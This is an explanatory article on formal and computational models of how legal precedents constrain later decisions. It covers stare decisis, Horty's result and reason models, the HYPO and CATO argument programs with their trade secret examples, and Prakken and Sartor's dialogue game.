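# Formal Models of Precedential Constraint

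## What it means for past decisions to force a new one

Formal models of precedential constraint are exact accounts, in logic or computer code, of how earlier decisions limit later ones. Most come from AI and law, a field that builds computational models of legal reasoning. They mainly deal with the common law, the part of English and American law that judges have made case by case. Under the doctrine of precedent, or stare decisis, a court has to respect earlier decisions on the same point of law, including some it thinks were wrong. It is hard to say exactly what the doctrine requires, but a program that reasons from past cases needs an exact answer.

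A statute applies to new cases in a plain way. If the code requires drivers to register their vehicles, anyone who drives an unregistered one has broken the rule. A court decision concerns particular people and facts, so it is less obvious what it commits anyone to beyond those facts. The same is true of any behavior that people specify by examples. A developer who marks a few hundred requests to an AI system as ones to answer or refuse has settled those requests, but still has to work out which new requests the marks settle.

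### A bedtime dispute

The philosopher John Horty (2025) introduces the problem with an example about a family. Jack and Jo have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their two children, Emma, who has just turned nine, and Max, who is twelve. One night Emma asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next day Max asks Jack the same question. He has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or done his homework. Jack says no, because of the homework.

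Max has a decent complaint. Jo's decision is a precedent, meaning a past decision with its facts, its outcome and (here) the reason she gave. Her reason looks like a rule that children aged nine or older can stay up, and Max is twelve. Jack can answer that Emma had no homework outstanding. Lawyers call this distinguishing, which means declining to follow a precedent because of a relevant difference. Jack can do this without claiming that Jo was wrong about Emma. If he claimed that and set her decision aside, he would be overruling it, which the parents' agreement doesn't allow him to do.

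Courts routinely do what Jack did. Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, gives the example of a trustee who wrongly hands over trust property to someone who pays nothing for it. A court orders the recipient to give it back, although she acted in good faith. In a later case the recipient has again paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift to her disadvantage. A court may distinguish an earlier decision in this way even if it has no power to overrule it. The English Court of Appeal, for example, could not overrule the House of Lords, the country's highest court until 2009, but it could distinguish the Lords' decisions.

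After Jack's ruling the household has a new rule, that children with unfinished homework cannot stay up. Jo's rule has changed too. It now covers children aged nine or older unless they have failed to do their homework. And here is the puzzle. If Jack may rewrite Jo's rule when it gives an answer he does not want, in what sense did it ever bind him? The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson called this a paradox, and the philosopher of law Joseph Raz, building on Simpson's work, gave what has become the usual reply. Later courts may rewrite the rule of a precedent, but only on two conditions:

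- The change may only narrow the rule, by adding restrictions to it.
- The narrowed rule must still support the outcome of the case it came from, and of any later case that relied on it.

Jack's "unless they have failed to do their homework" meets the requirements because it only removes children from Jo's rule and still lets Emma stay up. If he had written "girls can stay up" instead, Max would still have to go to bed, but the new rule would not be a narrowing of Jo's, since it would let a seven-year-old girl watch TV and Jo's would not. If he had written "children aged nine or older who have finished their dinner can stay up", the rule would be narrower than Jo's and Max would again have to go to bed. But Emma had not finished her dinner either, so under this rule she would have had to go to bed too, which violates the requirement to preserve earlier outcomes.

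So Jack is not free to do as he likes, but the conditions look arbitrary. A court that narrows a rule presumably thinks it is improving the rule, and it is hard to see why it should be allowed to improve rules only in this way. Raz suggested that a later court should make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if faced with the new facts. Another legal theorist, Frederick Schauer, proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Lamond objects that courts often draw distinctions without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and that they do not typically start from a presumption against distinguishing. The two Raz/Simpson conditions may well describe what courts do, but they need some other justification.

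### Factors, fact situations and case bases

To model the example of Emma and Max exactly, we first have to decide which facts matter. Formal models usually use a list of factors, which are yes-or-no fact patterns that each favor one side. In a lawsuit, the sides are the plaintiff, who brings the claim, and the defendant. In the household, they are staying up and going to bed. In this example, "aged nine or older" and "chores done" favor staying up, and "dinner unfinished" and "homework unfinished" favor bed.

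A fact situation consists of the relevant facts of a case, without an outcome. Emma's contains three factors: she is nine or older, her chores are done and her dinner is unfinished. Max's contains the same three and unfinished homework. Both leave out everything else, including the three-year age difference between the children and the program they wanted to watch. This is a strong simplification, because someone must choose how to describe the facts before listing the factors. In a case about a decomposing snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, the court held the manufacturer liable to the person who fell ill, although the two had no contract. Lawyers could describe the bottle as a beverage, as something for human consumption or as any article that can injure people if its maker is careless, and how widely the decision applies depends on which description they use.

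The case base is the set of precedents that a court takes into account when deciding a new case. An outcome is forced if the case base requires it, and permitted if the case base does not force the opposite outcome. If neither outcome is forced, the fact situation is undecided. The court may then decide for either side, and its decision joins the case base as a precedent for later cases.

When Max came to Jack, the case base contained only Jo's decision about Emma. Whether that decision forced Jack to let Max stay up depends on which part of a precedent is binding.

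### The rule, the result or the weighing of reasons

Perhaps a past decision binds later courts through its rule. On the strict version of this view, a rule announced in one case controls every later case that it fits, unless a court with the necessary authority overrules it. Max would therefore win whether or not he had done his homework. The legal theorist Larry Alexander has defended this position for decades. *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (Alexander, 2011) compares three models of precedent and concludes that only one is both constraining and coherent. Strict rules are attractive because they treat a whole class of cases alike despite their differences, which makes decisions predictable. But a court that followed them strictly would have to give up distinguishing, which every competent common lawyer practices. Judges also rarely state the rule of their decision explicitly,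 and when they do, the exact wording does not bind later courts. The looser version of the view, which allows courts to rewrite rules under the Raz/Simpson conditions, fits the practice much better but leaves open why those conditions should hold.

A second possibility is to disregard the court's explanation and treat only the facts and the outcome as binding. A later court must then decide for the same side only if the new facts are at least as strong for that side. This means that every factor that favored the winner is present again and the loser's side has no new factors in its favor. Horty's result model formalizes this a fortiori reasoning. Under it, Jack is free to refuse because Max's unfinished homework makes his case weaker than Emma's. The jurist Arthur Goodhart held a similar view earlier. He based a precedent's authority on its material facts and outcome, and gave little importance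 to how the judge had stated the reasons.

Under the result view, later courts need not argue about the judge's phrasing, but without the judge's reasoning it is hard to tell which facts were material. In the trust case, the recipient had paid nothing, which is also less than an adequate price, less than the market price and less than the beneficiary would have accepted. These descriptions lead to different answers for the next recipient, who has paid a token sum.

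Lamond proposes that a precedent records a court's judgment on the balance of reasons, which later courts must treat as correct. Jo ranked Emma's age, a reason to let her stay up, above her dinner, a reason not to. A ranking derived from a decision is called a priority. Horty's reason model, which grew out of Lamond's proposal, requires later decisions to be consistent with the priorities set by earlier ones. Jack may therefore not refuse Max because of the dinner, since Jo ranked it below age, but he may refuse because of the homework, which Jo never weighed against age.

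Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a legal example. An airline refuses to let a passenger board with a crocodile that is on a leash or in a cage. Although the crocodile is restrained, a court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. The next case involves a passenger with an assistance dog, which is also restrained and also a risk. The court cannot find for this passenger on the ground that the dog is restrained, because the court ranked risk above restraint in the crocodile case. It may do so on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a reason that was absent from the earlier case.

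On this view, the Raz/Simpson conditions no longer look arbitrary. They rule out a rewriting that would have sent Emma to bed, because it contradicts Jo's ranking of age over dinner, but they allow an exception for homework, which contradicts no earlier ranking. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that two seemingly different models of constraint are equivalent: one in which courts modify rules within limits, and one in which they add to a shared ranking of reasons. Horty prefers the second description, in which each court adds only what its own case required it to decide.

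The weighing view faces a problem when a judge thinks a precedent was mistaken. Such a judge believes the reasons never supported the earlier outcome, so any difference seems enough to justify avoiding it, such as the first trust case concerning shares and the new one land. Lamond replies that the difference must make a stronger case against the earlier outcome than the original facts did on their own. Alexander has argued that judges cannot in general make such comparisons. Formal models mostly avoid this dispute by using a list of factors. The difference between land and shares is a ground for distinguishing only if someone has put it on the list and assigned it to a side. This makes the models precise and moves much of the disagreement to how the list is drawn up.

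Two further evenings show how far the views come apart. Take Jo's decision about Emma as the only precedent. Suppose that Max asks again when only his dinner is unfinished, and that Emma asks again when she has done her homework but has skipped her chores and left her dinner. (On the list above, finished chores favor staying up, but skipped chores are not a factor for bed.)

| Fact situation | Strict rule | Result | Weighing of reasons |
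|---|---|---|---|
| Max, only dinner unfinished | staying up forced | staying up forced | staying up forced |
| Emma, chores skipped and dinner unfinished | staying up forced | undecided | staying up forced |
| Max, homework and dinner unfinished | staying up forced | undecided | undecided |

On the weighing view, Emma must be allowed to stay up on her second request, because Jo rested her decision on age alone and nothing new favors bed. On the result view, Emma's case is weaker than before because this time she hasn't done the chores. To refuse her, Jack could announce that Jo's permission had depended on the chores all along, and that the rule covers only children aged nine or older who have done them. This rule is narrower than Jo's and still lets Emma stay up on the first night, so the Raz/Simpson conditions, as worded above, allow it. The rule-based account therefore matches the weighing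 of reasons only if narrowing is limited to exceptions that rest on a reason for the other side, like Jack's earlier "unless".

Real courts do make Jack's new move, treating a fact that the earlier court did not rely on as having been necessary to the outcome. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation, and shows that if courts may do it without limit, the weighing view becomes equivalent to the result view, so Jo's stated reason adds no constraint. Mullins prefers to class the practice as a constrained kind of overruling rather than as distinguishing, and looks for additional limits on when courts may use it. This preserves the difference between the last two columns of the table, but it also means that some of what judges present as a careful reading of a precedent is a partial rejection of it.

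## HYPO and CATO: arguing both sides of a trade secret dispute

The first programs that reasoned from precedents modeled how lawyers use past cases to argue for a client, and set aside the question of what binds a court. The earliest was HYPO, which Kevin Ashley wrote in the late 1980s for his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, under Edwina Rissland's supervision. A user enters the facts of a dispute, and HYPO outlines the arguments on both sides and cites past cases to support them. It covers only the misuse of trade secrets under American law, and its database contains thirty cases.

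In a trade secret lawsuit the plaintiff, usually a company, complains that a competitor has used its confidential information. The information must be valuable, and the plaintiff must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The defendant must have used it knowing that it was confidential, or obtained it by dubious means such as bribery or deception. Defendants typically reply that the information was available from legitimate sources, or that they developed it themselves. Lawyers compare the facts with those of earlier cases because no general rule determines how much effort is reasonable, or how many outsiders a company can tell before the information is no longer secret.

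### How HYPO analyzes a dispute

HYPO compares cases along dimensions, which are features with ordered values that favor a side more or less strongly. One of its thirteen dimensions is the number of outsiders who learned the secret from the plaintiff. The plaintiff's claim is strongest at zero and weakens as the number rises. Another dimension is the plaintiff's security measures. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, ranks these from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and restrictions on visitors, to restrictions on where employees may go.

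AcaWiki's *But, see, accord*, a summary of an early paper on HYPO, lists five parts of each dimension besides its scale: the facts that must be present for the dimension to apply, the key facts among them, the kind of change that strengthens a side's position, the legal claims for which the dimension matters, and the past cases filed under it.

HYPO first identifies which dimensions apply to the dispute and which are near misses, which would apply if the facts were slightly different. It then retrieves the past cases that share dimensions with the dispute and sorts them by overlap. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares with the dispute every dimension that the other shares, plus at least one more.

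The test for citing a precedent is lenient. In Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, a party can cite a precedent decided for its side if the new dispute is at least as strong for that side as the precedent on at least one dimension. A plaintiff who restricted employees' movements can therefore cite a case in which a plaintiff won after restricting only visitors, even if the new claim is weaker in every other respect. Under this test, both sides will often have a precedent to cite.

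### Bryce against Robinson

Ashley's 1990 book on HYPO contains an exchange that Prakken still uses to explain the program. The facts of the new dispute support both sides. The plaintiff took security measures, and the defendant knew the information was confidential. But the plaintiff had disclosed information during their negotiations, and the information was "reverse engineerable", meaning that a competitor could work out the secret by studying the product.

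The plaintiff starts by citing Bryce, a case that the plaintiff won. In Bryce too, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential. The plaintiff argues that these similarities call for the same outcome.

HYPO then generates every reply open to the defendant, including some that distinguish Bryce. In Bryce, the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information, and the two companies' products were identical. Both facts helped the plaintiff, and neither is present in the new dispute. The information in the new dispute could also be reverse engineered, which helps the defendant and was not true in Bryce. HYPO looks only for differences that make the plaintiff's new claim weaker than the one in Bryce. If the new defendant had also bribed an employee, that would be another difference, but the defendant could not use it because it would strengthen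 the plaintiff's claim.

The defendant can also respond with a counterexample, a citable precedent with the opposite outcome. Here the defendant can cite Robinson, in which the plaintiff had made disclosures during negotiations and lost.

In the third and last step, the plaintiff distinguishes Robinson. Here the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential, neither of which was true in Robinson. Each side has now cited a case and distinguished the other's, but HYPO has no step that weighs the three differences from Bryce against the two from Robinson.

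### Invented cases

HYPO is named after hypotheticals, the invented cases that lawyers and law teachers use to test arguments. The program makes them by changing the dispute along its dimensions. It can strengthen or weaken one side's position, push a value to an extreme, or add the missing fact that would make a near-miss dimension apply. In the dispute above, adding a promise not to disclose would remove one of the defendant's three grounds for distinguishing Bryce. Raising the number of outsiders who know the secret would give the defendant another ground.

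A lawyer can use such hypothetical variations to see how badly a damaging fact would hurt a case if it came to light, to fill a gap where the database has no precedent close to the dispute, or to attack a precedent that the opponent has cited. Later researchers adopted HYPO's distinctions and counterexamples much more than its hypotheticals, although hypotheticals are a natural way to test how far a precedent reaches.

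### CATO and the Motorola problem

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and his doctoral student Vincent Aleven developed CATO from 1991 to 1997. CATO was meant to teach beginning law students to argue with cases, and it replaced HYPO's dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent. For example, CATO records whether the plaintiff disclosed secrets to outsiders, but not how many outsiders learned them. This loses information, but it reduces a case to a short list that a student can take in at a glance. A side can cite a precedent if the same side won it and the two cases share at least one factor that favors that side.

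Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, explain the program with a problem called Motorola and two precedents from its database of 45 trade secret cases.

| Factor | Favors | Motorola (new) | Aries (plaintiff won) | Eaton (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant agreed not to disclose | plaintiff | yes | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes | yes |
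| Defendant tried to bribe employees | plaintiff | yes | | |
| Products identical | plaintiff | | yes | |
| Agreement not specific | defendant | yes | | yes |
| Secrets disclosed to outsiders | defendant | yes | | |
| Defendant developed the information itself | defendant | yes | | yes |
| Competitors knew the information | defendant | yes | | yes |
| Information reverse engineerable | defendant | | | yes |

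The plaintiff cites Aries because it shares the agreement and the security measures with Motorola. The defendant distinguishes Aries on the grounds that the products in Motorola are not identical and that Motorola has four factors favoring the defendant that Aries lacks. The defendant then cites Eaton, which shares every factor with Motorola that Aries does, plus three more. Eaton is therefore more on point than Aries, which in CATO makes it a particularly damaging counterexample. The plaintiff can still distinguish Eaton because the information in that case could be reverse engineered and nobody had tried to bribe the plaintiff's employees.

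Students arguing for the defendant found an answer to each point. They argued that if competitors already know a piece of information, it hardly matters that they could also learn it by studying the product. As for the bribe, the only related fact in the summary was that employees who changed companies received substantial salaries and bonuses. One student thought this was simply how companies attract skilled workers.

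If a court accepted both of these answers, the only remaining difference between Motorola and Eaton would be the disclosure to outsiders, which strengthens the defendant's position. The defendant would then have to win a fortiori. If the court rejected either answer, the result view from the previous section would leave Motorola undecided on these two precedents. The 1995 version of CATO could not produce either answer because it contained no information about what the factors mean or why they matter.

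It was still useful for testing ideas about what they mean. Another student proposed that security measures become irrelevant once outsiders or competitors have the information, since there is no longer a secret to protect. If so, the defendant should have won every case in the database with that combination of factors. The student searched for those cases and was surprised to find that the plaintiff had won some of them.

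### The factor hierarchy

CATO later included some of the knowledge that students had previously supplied themselves. Its factor hierarchy is a graph that links factors to intermediate concepts, and these concepts to the legal issues on which a claim depends. Aleven (2003), in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning*, identifies three ways lawyers use such knowledge that earlier models had left out: organizing arguments that draw on several cases, judging whether a difference between cases is significant, and assessing which precedents are relevant to a problem.

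A fragment that Prakken reproduces is enough to show how CATO handles differences. In simplified form it looks like this:

- Misuse of a trade secret
  - The information is a trade secret
    - The information is valuable
      - Unique product (supports)
    - The plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy
      - Defendant agreed not to disclose (supports)
      - Plaintiff took security measures (supports)
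      - Plaintiff made disclosures in negotiations (counts against)

Suppose a plaintiff cites a precedent in which the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information, and there is no such agreement in the new case. The defendant points out the difference. To emphasize it, the defendant moves up the hierarchy and argues that the plaintiff in the precedent had made efforts to maintain secrecy, whereas this plaintiff made none and so lacks an element of the claim.

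Now suppose the new plaintiff did take security measures. These support the same intermediate concept as the agreement did, so the plaintiff can reply that both plaintiffs made efforts to maintain secrecy, but in different ways. This is downplaying by substitution, in which another factor replaces the missing one.

The second kind of distinction is a fact that favors the other side and was absent from the precedent. Suppose that the new plaintiff made disclosures in negotiations and the plaintiff in the precedent did not. The defendant can emphasize this distinction by arguing that someone who gives information away is not trying to keep it secret. If the new defendant had agreed not to disclose what it learned, the plaintiff can downplay the distinction by cancellation, arguing that the agreement makes up for the disclosures and that, on balance, the plaintiff still tried to maintain secrecy.

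Both sides draw on the same graph, and when one side emphasizes a difference, the other can often downplay it. Ashley and Aleven (1997), in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*, report that CATO blocks an interpretation if other factors strongly contradict it and determines how abstractly to describe a difference. The hierarchy distinguishes strong links from weak ones for this purpose.

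However, two factors that support the same concept need not support it equally well. A locked door and a signed promise both help to keep a secret, but a court might well think that only the promise put the defendant under an obligation. A substitution gives the plaintiff an argument about the missing agreement, but the judge still has to decide whether it is good enough. Much also depends on who linked the factors to the concepts and why. AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, a summary of a 1997 paper by Aleven and Ashley, notes that the paper does not explain how they arrived at the hierarchy.

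The same summary lists eight argument moves in CATO. A user can draw an analogy to a favorable case, distinguish an unfavorable one, and emphasize or minimize a distinction. The user can also cite a favorable case to stress a strength or to argue that a weakness is not fatal. The last two moves answer an opponent's case with a counterexample that is equally on point or more on point. Researchers now test language models on these moves.

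### CATO in the classroom

Aleven and Ashley evaluated CATO with law students at Pittsburgh more than once. The 1995 study, which came before the hierarchy, involved 17 first-semester students. Seven worked with CATO in pairs for two sessions of two hours each. Ashley tutored them, and Aleven typed in the searches they dictated. The other ten had two classroom sessions of the same length with legal methods instructors. They worked on the same problems but searched for cases in Westlaw, a commercial database of court opinions.

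All the students took a written test before and after the instruction. The instructors who graded the tests did not know the CATO model. Aleven and Ashley also included answers that CATO had generated, without telling the graders. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| | Before: making arguments | Before: arguments and finding cases | After: making arguments | After: arguments and finding cases |
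|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATO group | 52 | 45 | 41 | 42 |
| Classroom group | 56 | 50 | 46 | 45 |
| CATO's own answers | 68 | | 78 | |

Scores were lower after the instruction, but the second test had different graders and differed in difficulty, so the drop does not mean that the students got worse. The classroom group did slightly better both times, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aleven and Ashley concluded that teaching with CATO was as good as classroom teaching but no better. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. It also could not separate the effect of the program from the effect of having its designer as a tutor.

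CATO's answers scored higher than any student's. This is some evidence that its moves resemble what law teachers look for, although Aleven and Ashley acknowledge that the answers may have scored higher partly because they were better organized or because they were printed.

The later trial lasted three weeks and was part of a legal writing course for first-year students. This time the comparison group learned in small groups with a highly experienced instructor. According to AcaWiki, the CATO students made statistically significant gains in basic argument skills, comparable to those of the other group. They were less well prepared to write a full legal memo. In blind grading, CATO's own answers were among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo.

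In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven blames the teaching method for the students' difficulty. They had practiced the skills one at a time, and he recommends that they face the full complexity from the start. He may be right about the students, but this does not explain why the program's own memos were weak. A memo has to combine many arguments into an assessment of the client's position, and a program that generates good individual moves can still do this poorly.

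### Arguments without a winner

Prakken describes HYPO and CATO as primarily rhetorical systems, which generate debates that good lawyers might have. Neither computes which side should win. This suited their teaching purpose, since students have to learn to argue for either side. It also fitted the designers' view of the law, as Aleven and Ashley call legal reasoning an ill-structured domain in which provably correct answers do not exist.

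Ashley and others later used the same kind of case data to predict outcomes. Predicting that a court will probably find for the plaintiff is different from concluding that the precedents require it to, because a court may predictably break with its precedents.

HYPO ranks precedents by how on point they are, but Prakken rejects treating the outcome of the most on-point precedent as forced, partly because the ranking ignores which side a shared factor favors. Suppose that a new plaintiff has all the strengths of a plaintiff who won but lacks one of that plaintiff's weaknesses. The missing weakness leaves the two cases with less in common, so the precedent is less on point, even though the new claim is stronger. The ranking also ignores degree, so a plaintiff who told the secret to two outsiders counts as similar to one who told it to two hundred.

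A better starting point is the definition of relevant differences that Ashley gave in his 1990 book to find grounds for distinguishing. It covers three kinds of difference between a precedent and a new case:

- A dimension that generally favors the side that won the precedent applied there and does not apply in the new case.
- A dimension that generally favors the other side applies in the new case and did not apply in the precedent.
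- Both cases have a value on some dimension, and the new value is not at least as favorable to the side that won the precedent.

Prakken suggests that one could turn this list directly into a test for forced outcomes. The outcome of a new case is forced if some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from it. Bryce does not force a win for the plaintiff under this test, because it has three relevant differences from the new case, and Robinson does not force a win for the defendant, because it has two. These precedents therefore leave the dispute undecided, which a lawyer reading HYPO's exchange could suspect but the program never computed.

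Under the test, any relevant difference, however trivial, is enough to escape a precedent. CATO's ways of downplaying a difference have no effect on the test. If a successful substitution or cancellation removed a difference from the list, precedents would force more outcomes, but somebody would have to decide which substitutions succeed. In the Motorola problem, that would mean deciding whether it matters that a company's rivals could have reverse engineered something they already knew.

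## Prakken and Sartor: precedents as rules and priorities in a dialogue

HYPO and CATO stop once both sides have argued. In the late 1990s, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor used formal logic to work out who wins such an exchange. Their *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game* (1998) represents a precedent as a structure of arguments and treats analogies and distinctions as ways to bring new premises into a dispute. Prakken's lecture slides, *Formalizing Practical Argumentation* (1998), describe the purpose of the dialogue game as testing a claim.

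### Two rules and a priority

In the simplest version, all the factors for the winner become the conditions of one rule, and all the factors for the loser become the conditions of another. A third statement gives the winner's rule priority. Jo's decision to let Emma stay up looks like this:

- Rule 1: aged nine or older and chores done ⇒ stay up
- Rule 2: dinner unfinished ⇒ go to bed
- Priority: Rule 1 outranks Rule 2

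The arrow marks a defeasible rule, which supports its conclusion unless there is a good enough counterargument. Rule 2 therefore still applies after Jo's decision and could still support sending a seven-year-old to bed. In HYPO, a party can cite only precedents that its own side won, but here it can also use a rule from the losing side, as Prakken does in one of his examples. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, later dropped the loser's rule and ranked reasons instead of rules.

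The priority is itself a conclusion, so the parties can argue about it. Jo might defend hers on the ground that nine-year-olds can judge for themselves when they are hungry, and Jack might dispute that. A party can also argue that one rule has priority because it comes from a more on-point precedent. Prakken and Sartor do not define how to measure on-pointness, and assume that the parties have already agreed on a measure.

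Many judgments have several steps. In the paper's example, a dispute about tax residence, a court first decides whether an employer is a domestic company and then uses the answer. The model can represent each step with its own rules and priorities, so a later party can rely on one step of a precedent without the rest.

### Max's claim, move by move

The game has two players. The proponent makes a claim and has to defend it, and the opponent tries to stop it. One argument can defeat another in three ways:

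- It proves something that the other argument assumed to be absent.
- It shows that a rule in the other argument does not apply.
- It reaches the opposite conclusion, and the rule it attacks does not have priority over its own.

If two arguments reach opposite conclusions and neither rule has priority, each defeats the other. Mutual defeat is enough for the opponent because it blocks the claim. The proponent must either make an argument that defeats the opponent's without being defeated in return, or show that the rule under attack has priority. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and the players may return to earlier moves. A claim is justified if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

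Suppose Max claims that he may stay up, with both his dinner and his homework unfinished.

1. Max starts with Rule 1. He is at least nine and his chores are done, so he may stay up.
2. Jack replies with Rule 2. Max has not finished his dinner, so he must go to bed. Nobody has yet shown which rule has priority, so this is enough to block Max.
3. Max cites the priority from Jo's decision. Rule 1 outranks Rule 2, so Jack's reply no longer works.
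4. Jack goes back to Max's first move and attacks it with the homework. He relies on a common-sense rule that children with unfinished homework go to bed.

To continue, Max would have to show that Rule 1 outranks the homework rule. Jo never compared the two, so Max has nothing to cite and loses.

Jack would also have lost if he had been the proponent. Max would have used Rule 1 to block his claim that Max must go to bed because of the homework, and Jack would have had no priority to cite either. Neither claim is justified, so the case is undecided, and the proponent loses. If children need permission to stay up, Max is the proponent and goes to bed. He watches TV if parents need a reason to send children to bed, because Jack is then the proponent.

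### Dropping a condition

Max met both conditions of Rule 1. In most disputes, something is missing. When Emma asks again after skipping her chores and leaving her dinner, Rule 1 no longer covers her. She can try to use it anyway by dropping a condition:

- Broadened rule: aged nine or older ⇒ stay up

This is how Prakken and Sartor model analogy. The party citing a precedent keeps the conditions that the new case meets and drops the others, in effect claiming that they were unnecessary. To distinguish the precedent, the other side attacks the broadened rule through a condition that is now missing. Jack can do this in a weak or a strong form:

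- Weak: no evidence that the chores are done ⇒ the broadened rule does not apply
- Strong: no evidence that the chores are done ⇒ go to bed

With the weak form, Jack claims only that age is not enough by itself. This defeats Emma's argument without giving a reason to send her to bed, and it does so even if the broadened rule has priority. With the strong form, Jack claims that skipped chores are a reason to send her to bed. This conflicts directly with the broadened rule, so the result depends on which of the two has priority.

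A distinction based on a new fact that favors the other side, like Max's homework, is an ordinary counterargument in the game and does not require a broadened rule.

It isn't obvious that Emma should be allowed to broaden the rule. Jo's decision shows that age and chores together outweighed the dinner, but not that age alone would have. Jo did mention only age, which helps Emma. But the same operation produces "chores done ⇒ stay up", which a four-year-old could use after putting away some toys. In trade secret law, a plaintiff could reduce the rule from Bryce to "security measures ⇒ the plaintiff wins", and any company that locked its doors would have an argument. In the logic, these are all the same kind of broadening. The Raz/Simpson conditions, by contrast, allow later courts only to narrow a rule. A court that broadens one extends it to cases the earlier court did not decide.

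Prakken and Sartor consider two ways to determine what follows from the precedents. If every possible broadening and distinction counts, no analogy can justify a conclusion, because the other side can always distinguish a broadened rule. If only the premises that the parties have introduced count, an analogy can succeed until someone distinguishes it, so Emma would win if Jack forgot about the chores. That makes sense in a trial, where a party can lose by failing to raise a point, but it makes the outcome depend on the parties' skill in arguing. Counting every possible distinction is a better way to find out what a case base requires.

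Prakken and Sartor do not think it a serious drawback that analogies fail under the stricter approach. Judges have discretion to evaluate the parties' arguments, and the model can include their evaluations as additional priorities. This is realistic, but the judge then supplies the decisive premise when the precedents do not settle a dispute.

In *Arguing With Cases*, Bench-Capon (1997) objects that an earlier version of the model reasons with information extracted from cases rather than with the cases themselves. When a lawyer cites a counterexample, much of its force comes from the other facts it shares with the dispute, but a party choosing which rule to broaden in the game does not have to consider those facts. Bench-Capon also notes that the model covers only four of CATO's eight argument moves.

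### A cocktail and the ASPIC+ schemes

A later paper, *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013), includes more of CATO by rewriting its moves as argument schemes. These are templates for arguments that hold unless someone gives a reason to reject them. ASPIC+ is a general framework for building arguments and working out which ones survive attack. An attacker can dispute a premise, argue for the opposite conclusion, or deny that the conclusion follows in this instance. The last kind of attack, called an undercutter, works however strong the original argument is.

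Their example is a real lawsuit. A bartender named Tony Mason invented a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, made from Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. He discussed it with a sales representative of the distillery, and about a year later the company was developing a national promotion for it. Mason said he had parted with the recipe because he had been promised that his band would appear in the promotion. The jury found for him and awarded him one dollar. (*The Simpsons* based an episode on the case.)

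In their example, Prakken and colleagues treat Mason's case as undecided and cite Bryce, the plaintiff's precedent in HYPO's exchange. In that case, Bryce, a software company, presented a potential customer with a method for designing information systems, and the customer then wrote a manual that copied the method.

| Factor | Favors | Mason (new) | Bryce (plaintiff won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes |
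| Defendant knew the information was confidential | plaintiff | yes | yes |
| Unique product | plaintiff | yes | |
| Defendant agreed not to disclose | plaintiff | | yes |
| Products identical | plaintiff | | yes |
| Plaintiff made disclosures in negotiations | defendant | yes | yes |
| Information reverse engineerable | defendant | yes | |

Mason's argument uses two schemes. The first derives a preference from the precedent, Bryce. Bryce and the new case share two factors for the plaintiff and one for the defendant, and the plaintiff won Bryce, so the two plaintiff factors outweigh the defendant's one. The second applies this preference to the new case and concludes that Mason should win. Both schemes use only the shared factors, so broadening is built into them.

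The distillery can undercut the argument in three places. It can say that competitors could work out Mason's recipe, which was not true of Bryce's method. Mason can reply that, under CATO's factor hierarchy, his unique product cancels this weakness. The distillery can then point out that it never agreed to keep the recipe secret. Mason can offer his security measures as a substitute for the agreement. But Mason has no reply when the distillery points out that the products in Bryce were identical, and this difference alone defeats his argument.

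The substitution for the agreement is generous to Mason. Bryce had both security measures and the agreement, so Mason's security measures count once as a similarity between the cases and again as a replacement for the agreement he lacks. The definition of substitution permits this double counting because it requires only that the new case contain some factor for the same side under the same abstract concept.

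The schemes state each premise separately, so it is clear what the parties would have to argue about next. Mason could say that the products were identical in his case too, and that CATO's analysts left this out as too obvious to mention. He could also say that identical products are too minor a factor to distinguish the cases. The distillery could attack the preference with a precedent in which the defendant won despite the same balance of factors. Either side could in principle challenge the hierarchy, although Prakken and colleagues keep it fixed in their example.

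The framework lets a party support a disputed premise with another argument. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues note in *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions* that a premise may come straight from the stored data or from a further scheme. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) provides schemes for three stages of a decision: judging that a factor is present in the facts, resolving the legal issues, and reaching an outcome.

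Some of CATO's moves fit less well. When a plaintiff emphasizes an additional strength, the resulting scheme has the same conclusion and premises as the main argument, plus extra premises that are logically redundant. Prakken and colleagues keep the scheme because a lawyer may want to reassure a judge that the decision is not a close one.

### What the dialogue adds to a test of forced outcomes

Leaving counterexamples aside, Mason's argument would survive without CATO's ways of downplaying differences only if his case had no relevant differences from Bryce. Prakken's later test of forced outcomes has the same condition. Substitution and cancellation let a precedent support more conclusions than the test does, but only if one trusts the hierarchy.

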